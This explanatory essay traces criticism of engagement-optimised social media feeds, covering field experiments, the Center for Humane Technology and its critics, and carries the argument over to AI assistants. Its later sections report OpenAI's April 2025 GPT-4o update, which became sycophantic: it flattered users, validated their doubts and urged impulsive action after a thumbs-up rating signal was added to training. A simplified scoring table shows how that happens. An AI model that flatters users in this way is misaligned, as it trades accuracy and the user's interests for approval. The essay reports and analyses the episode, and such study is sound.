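Adding measures of quality to an engagement ranking can raise retention further, but only after a delay. Facebook removed many of its quality terms, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these people were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Companies usually test a new feature for a week or two before launch. In both cases, a test that short would have wrongly suggested that the quality measures reduce use.

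*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers surveyed more than 10,000 people and found that many continue with recommended items after realising they don't want them. In an experiment on a video platform with millions of users, they stopped treating this kind of viewing as a sign of interest. The share of people who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%, a substantial gain for a platform of that size.

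These findings could help persuade a company, but retention is still a measure of behaviour, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people may return out of habit or for lack of an alternative. *Digital Addiction* suggests that a good deal of use happens for such reasons. Survey answers would get closer to what users want, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted answers in their ranking. At one platform, however, the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that adjusting ranking can change how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom affects wellbeing or overall satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect.

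### Six months of rearranged feeds

Detecting such small effects takes a large, long experiment. Stray, Baker and colleagues ran one in 2024, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), testing five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers. Four of the rankings aimed mainly to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, and the fifth aimed mainly to inform people about the news.

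Earlier field experiments gave mixed results on hostility. In 2020, academics working with Meta tested chronological feeds, feeds without reshares and feeds with fewer like-minded sources, and none measurably changed political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in hostility. But when Piccardi and colleagues (2025) demoted polarizing posts on X for ten days, hostility fell by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

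Stray and his colleagues didn't need the platforms' permission, because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed the rearranged version. The control group's posts also went through the server but kept their original order, so that any delay was equal across groups. The final sample was 9,386 American adults, who used the extension between September 2024 and February 2025. They answered surveys when they joined, before the presidential election and before the inauguration.

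The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A negative number means less hostility in the first column and worse results in the other two. Asterisks mark effects statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Partisan hostility | Experience of the platforms | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Promote constructive posts, demote toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
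| Replace political posts with ones that defy stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
| Replace political posts with ones both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add news from credible, varied sources | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| **All five together** | **−0.027*** | **−0.038*** | **−0.003** |

Together the rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that this reverses about two and a half years of the rise in American polarization. Use hardly changed. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X is evidence against the assumption that platforms have already found the ranking that holds people longest.

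Users' own experience got slightly worse, even though the feed was apparently better for the country's politics. The column on experience combines questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. The decline came mostly from the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is upsetting, that contradiction is unpleasant, and that the new posts may have pushed out ones that people valued.

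Wellbeing did not change measurably on a standard set of five questions, such as how often people had felt cheerful or woken up rested. The combined estimate was almost exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. That whole range is below the gains from leaving Facebook (0.060) or Instagram (0.041), though the two experiments asked different questions of different people. The estimates for individual rankings are less precise, and the ranking that demoted toxic posts could have improved wellbeing by about 0.05.

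The experiment shows that making feeds less hostile doesn't make people noticeably happier as a by-product. It didn't test whether ranking for wellbeing works, because none of the five rankings used a prediction of how a post would affect the user's life or of what the user would endorse on looking back.

### How much could these experiments miss?

Changing how posts are ranked may do little for wellbeing. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026) argues that time on social media predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*, also notes a lack of clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. If leaving an app altogether improves mood by only 0.04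 to 0.06 standard deviations, reordering its posts probably won't help much. Even those gains were self-reported by participants who knew they were in an experiment.

Stray and colleagues' partial answer is that their intervention was weak, because the extension worked only in desktop browsers and most people use social media mainly on their phones. A platform could change every feed on every device, and could also change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. An experiment on a few thousand scattered users doesn't change those incentives. The Polish party turned negative because of changes to millions of other people's feeds, not because of its own feed.

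An experiment on a small group of users can miss how a new ranking changes what creators post, which is a good reason to distrust a null result. But the missing effect could help or harm users. Stray and colleagues expect creators to become more constructive if constructive posts do well. Facebook had similar hopes in 2018, but creators learned to get comments by making people angry. Measuring the effect would require changing the feeds of a whole community at once, which only a platform can do.

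Australia's ban on social media for under-16s is meant to take whole friendship groups off the apps together, on a scale no deactivation experiment has matched. If teenagers' wellbeing improves, that will be evidence about the effects of collective social media use, but not about how a differently ranked feed would have affected them.

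## How did the campaign against engagement move from feeds to AI assistants?

In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a design ethicist at Google, wrote a slide deck called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". It spread widely, and the next year he gave a talk in Brussels on "Time Well Spent", a phrase he had developed with James Williams and Joe Edelman. The three wanted technology to fit people's basic needs and values instead of maximising their time on devices. Harris left Google at the end of 2015. In 2018 he founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando.

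Harris often compared a phone to a slot machine. People keep checking it because they can't predict when it will offer something good, and he thought designers had a duty to weaken that pull. Stray and his co-authors wrote for people who build ranking systems, while the Center mostly addressed the public and legislators. Harris testified to Congress in 2019 and 2020. In September 2020 Netflix released "The Social Dilemma", a documentary in which Harris and other former insiders describe how platforms hold people's attention. In its acted scenes, three men representing an algorithm decide what will keep a teenage boy looking at his phone. About 38 million households watched the film in its first month.

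### What changed, and who changed it

Mark Zuckerberg adopted Harris's slogan in January 2018, when he said he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent". He was announcing the "meaningful social interactions" ranking, which still measured engagement, by counting comments and reshares.

That June, Apple announced Screen Time, which shows people how long they use each app and lets them set limits, and Google introduced similar tools. The campaign had helped make phone use a public issue, but others were also pressing for change. In January 2018, two large Apple shareholders had publicly asked the company for better parental controls. In *Digital Addiction*, participants who could set limits for themselves used their phones less. Such tools can therefore help, but they don't change how the feed is ranked.

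In *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, a 2026 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, Harris points to countries that are banning social media for children under 15 or 16, and to age checks on Apple devices. He says many people had worked for age checks for over a decade. He also recalls that he and Raskin talked in 2013 about the need for a trial of social media like the tobacco trials, and says one is now happening. But families and their lawyers brought those cases, and the internal Facebook documents that did much to turn opinion came from Frances Haugen, a former employee who gave one of her early long interviews to the Center's podcast.

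The Center can fairly claim to have supplied much of the vocabulary and a large audience. Nobody has evidence of what Apple or the Australian parliament would have done without it, so any larger claim would be unsupported.

### Who defines thriving?

"Time well spent" could mean time that the user, looking back, is glad to have spent, which would make the user's considered preference the standard. The Center for Humane Technology now asks for something more demanding. In *Humane Product Design*, it tells builders to develop a rigorous definition of "genuine thriving" and let it guide what they make. It warns that without one, products will optimise imitations of thriving, such as engagement in place of real connection.

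Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening, says he enjoys it, and says the same when asked a year later. His revealed, stated and considered preferences all favour the chatbot. A builder who believes that people need human company to thrive could still conclude that the product is failing him. The Center is asking for a standard of flourishing that the builder applies.

The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. The Center answers, much as Stray does, that no design is neutral, so designers should make their values explicit. It also wants products to feel humane to the most vulnerable person they affect. Explicit values are easier to criticise than hidden ones, but publishing a definition of thriving doesn't give the man any say in it.

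### The critics of the campaign

"The Prodigal Techbro", a 2020 essay by the technology policy writer Maria Farrell, criticizes former technology executives who discover that their industry does harm and promptly become moral authorities on how to fix it. They show little remorse and lose little themselves, while activists who gave the same warnings for years, often for little money, go unheard. Harris fits this description well, as does Raskin, who helped to invent infinite scrolling. Farrell wanted such people to learn from earlier critics and make room for them, not to keep quiet.

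Farrell was mainly concerned with who gets heard, which affects the remedies people consider. A campaign led by designers may look first to better design and only later to workers' rights or antitrust law. One can reply that Harris's career has no bearing on whether he is right, and that insiders know things outsiders don't, but this doesn't address her main concern.

Facebook published a rebuttal of "The Social Dilemma" in October 2020, complaining that the film was sensational and left out people who currently worked at the companies or took a different view. To the charge that it built its products to be addictive, Facebook replied that its 2018 changes to the feed had cut the time people spent on it by 50 million hours a day, which a company trying to maximise use would not have done. This is a good point against the film's cruder scenes, but it is weaker than it looks. Facebook was also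 worried about the decline in posts and comments, and could have accepted less viewing time to get more of that kind of engagement.

Other critics thought the campaign overstated the evidence. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about the power of its products but presents them as threats. The experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram give this objection some support, because they found only small average gains in mood. In the 2026 podcast, Raskin still spoke of teachers watching their pupils' "cognitive decline" as though it were undisputed.

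The Center's best defence is its concern for the most vulnerable users. A few people could be seriously harmed even if the average effect is small, and a survey of thousands of adults might easily miss that harm. But the campaign has often made claims about all users, which this defence doesn't support.

### From feeds to chatbots

The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* (2026) sets out seven principles for artificial intelligence. Those on jobs, surveillance and international limits have little to do with feeds, but the third, that AI design should centre on human wellbeing, repeats the earlier argument against engagement in feeds almost unchanged. According to the Center, companies have found that emotionally dependent users chat for longer and supply more data, so they build chatbots that "mimic intimacy, validate beliefs, and keep users coming back". The second principle is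 that companies owe the public a duty of care and should face consequences when their products do foreseeable harm.

The Center had already helped test that second idea in court. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The Center advised her legal team. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death. The Center also advised the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in ways that fostered dependence. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

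The Center's role is easier to trace in these cases than in Apple's or Facebook's decisions. Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents, which surveys can't. But lawsuits are poor evidence of how common a harm is, because plaintiffs start from a tragedy and work back to its cause.

### How thumbs-up ratings helped to produce a flatterer

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic, and described in its posts how the problem arose.

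After a language model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that these signals may cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules, and whether users like it. The relative weights of the signals shape the resulting model.

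The April update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In a simplified example, a woman asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, and training favours the answer with the higher total score.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Score from the other signals** | **0.70** | **0.40** |
| Chance of a thumbs-up (weight 1) | 50% | 90% |
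| **Score with the rating added** | **1.20** | **1.30** |

The flattering answer ranks higher once the rating has a weight above 0.75. Adding the user's own verdict therefore promotes the worse answer here, although it moved the better post up in the example of the argumentative post and the friend's news.

OpenAI's early assessment is that something like this happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

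The checks before launch had mostly looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

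A thumbs-up is a stated judgement, much closer to a survey answer than to dwell time or a habit of scrolling. Critics of feeds had often blamed companies for watching what people did instead of asking them. OpenAI did ask, and the answers still misled it. The woman rates the advice within seconds, when she knows how it made her feel but not how the restaurant will do. She may also be asking because she can't judge the answer herself.

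In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring the company closer to optimizing for considered preference, but it would be difficult in practice because, if a user is unhappy with ChatGPT a year later, OpenAI would have to work out which of several hundred answers was to blame.

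Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. Lowe had by then worked with Joe Edelman, one of the originators of "Time Well Spent", on ways of asking people about their values so that AI systems could follow them. OpenAI defends the data on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Milli and colleagues relied on clicks on "see less often" for a similar reason. Lowe and OpenAI could both be right, because a company could use thumbs-down ratings to detect problems without rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings.

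OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the episode. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' stated rules, cites the episode as a case where a model didn't. The episode also bears on the Center's claim that companies build chatbots for dependence. OpenAI's account describes carelessness about a signal, not a plan to make anyone dependent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing it that way, but a model can come to flatter people without anybody intending it.

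### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim at

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT should help users think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than give a straight answer.

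OpenAI tracks whether people return to ChatGPT each day, week or month, because it takes this as a sign that the product is useful. Platforms at Stray's workshop favoured this measure, known as retention, and it has the same weakness here, because people also return out of habit. OpenAI argued that its interests match its users', since people who get real help will keep subscribing. That argument became less convincing in January 2026, when the company announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits OpenAI to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but the company must still decide which time is beneficial.

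Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to train the values and behaviour of its AI assistant, Claude. The document lists five things for Claude to attend to when it helps someone: the request, the goal behind it, the unspoken standards an answer should meet, the person's right to make decisions about their own life, and their long-term flourishing. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend is good for them and not because they feel compelled to.

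Their test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so writing it for them is fine. If they have said they want to improve, it may not be. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other support too.

This is considered preference, but Claude usually has to guess it. Stray and colleagues proposed showing people a record of their use and asking them about it, whereas Claude is in the middle of a conversation and often knows little about the person. To guard against paternalism, Askell and colleagues suggest drawing on humanity's accumulated wisdom, such as the general view that flattery and fostering isolation are corrosive and that moralising is disrespectful. This wisdom will settle the easy cases but is little help with the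 lonely man who is content with his chatbot.

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, object that the constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend tying them to human rights law. That would give outsiders a firmer standard to hold Anthropic to, though human rights law wasn't written to settle how often a person should talk to a chatbot. Anthropic appears not to have replaced the January text since. The company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, so the document is evidence of what Anthropic intends, not of how users fare.

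OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, human agency and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against optimising for immediate approval, which fails people where they most need help. The passage also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces their judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but it may not treat that prediction as a decision he has already made.

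Despite their different styles, the two companies both want the assistant to raise a concern and then usually respect the user's choice. They differ more over whose idea of a good life the assistant may use to decide whether a concern is worth raising.

### Should an assistant simply defer?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that machines should serve human preferences. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he calls "putting in values" a mistake and prefers the word "preferences" because it carries no moral judgement. His own preferences include getting the right pizza and not having the machine accidentally destroy the human race. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that Nina Panickssery, a safety researcher at Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She thinks there are no objective values to impose, so AI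 companies should help users do "whatever they'd want".

The case for deferring to users holds even without her scepticism about morality. Users know their own circumstances better than a company does, and they disagree about how to live. A mistaken standard built into one assistant would also reach hundreds of millions of people at once.

In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong foundation for aligning AI. A preference orders options but leaves out the reasons for the order. Someone may decline a drink because she dislikes the taste or because she promised to stop, and an assistant that records only the refusal will misjudge what to offer next. People also face choices between goods they can't rank on a single scale, such as a career and a family. The paper proposes that an assistant should meet standards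 appropriate to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. For example, we expect a good doctor or teacher to do more than satisfy us, but we don't think they are entitled to run our lives.

Someone who favors deferring to people's preferences can reply that these include their promises, and that the assistant should simply learn them better. That reply fails once the assistant starts to change what people want. Russell has argued that feeds trained to get clicks may make users' tastes more predictable. If a year of flattery leaves someone with a preference for flattery, it is unclear whether serving her preferences means serving the old ones or the new. On the role-based view, the assistant still shouldn't flatter her, because flattering a client is bad practice in an adviser whatever the client has come to enjoy. But nobody has yet arranged the negotiation over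 the role's standards, and for now the developers write them.

Some people are drawn to both views. *An immediate danger from AI* describes a tension between the liberal belief that people should get more of what they want and the belief that they should get what helps them become better. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill favours a middle path, in which AI systems might help users reflect on their values without promoting a particular moral view. This approach still makes a value judgement, though a modest one, that reflection is good for people.

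### Where the comparison with feeds breaks down

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", a remark that jasmi.news connects with sycophantic assistants. OpenAI has also argued the opposite, saying in *The power of personalized AI* that AI is a tool that users can adapt to their needs, not a social media platform.

A feed has to infer what people want from how they respond to what it shows them, whereas an assistant usually starts with a request. Stray and his co-authors observed that many problems with feeds ease when people make their intent clear. An assistant doesn't need a theory of wellbeing to give someone the train timetable they asked for. Much of what people do with assistants is like this, and the criticism made of feeds hardly applies to it.

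The case against engagement applies better to AI assistants when the user's request is ambiguous. A person who asks "Is my business plan any good?" may want an assessment or encouragement, and flattery can pass for either. The assistant can learn the topic from an explicit request, but not always which answer the person would be glad of later.

Assistants also write their content, while feeds select from what other people have posted. An assistant can therefore flatter a user without relying on a suitable post, and can tailor the flattery to details the user has just supplied. The Center worries that AI will adapt to each person's weaknesses. OpenAI found that stored memories of past chats worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

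The same difference makes some faults easier to repair. When Facebook rewarded comments, publishers and political parties learned to provoke them, and no single change to the ranking could undo that. An assistant's developer controls the model that writes the responses, so OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day without having to change how outside creators behaved. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault could affect many people. Users whose assistant agrees with everything also may not encounter a second opinion unless they look for one, whereas a feed of quarrelling strangers exposes them to some disagreement.
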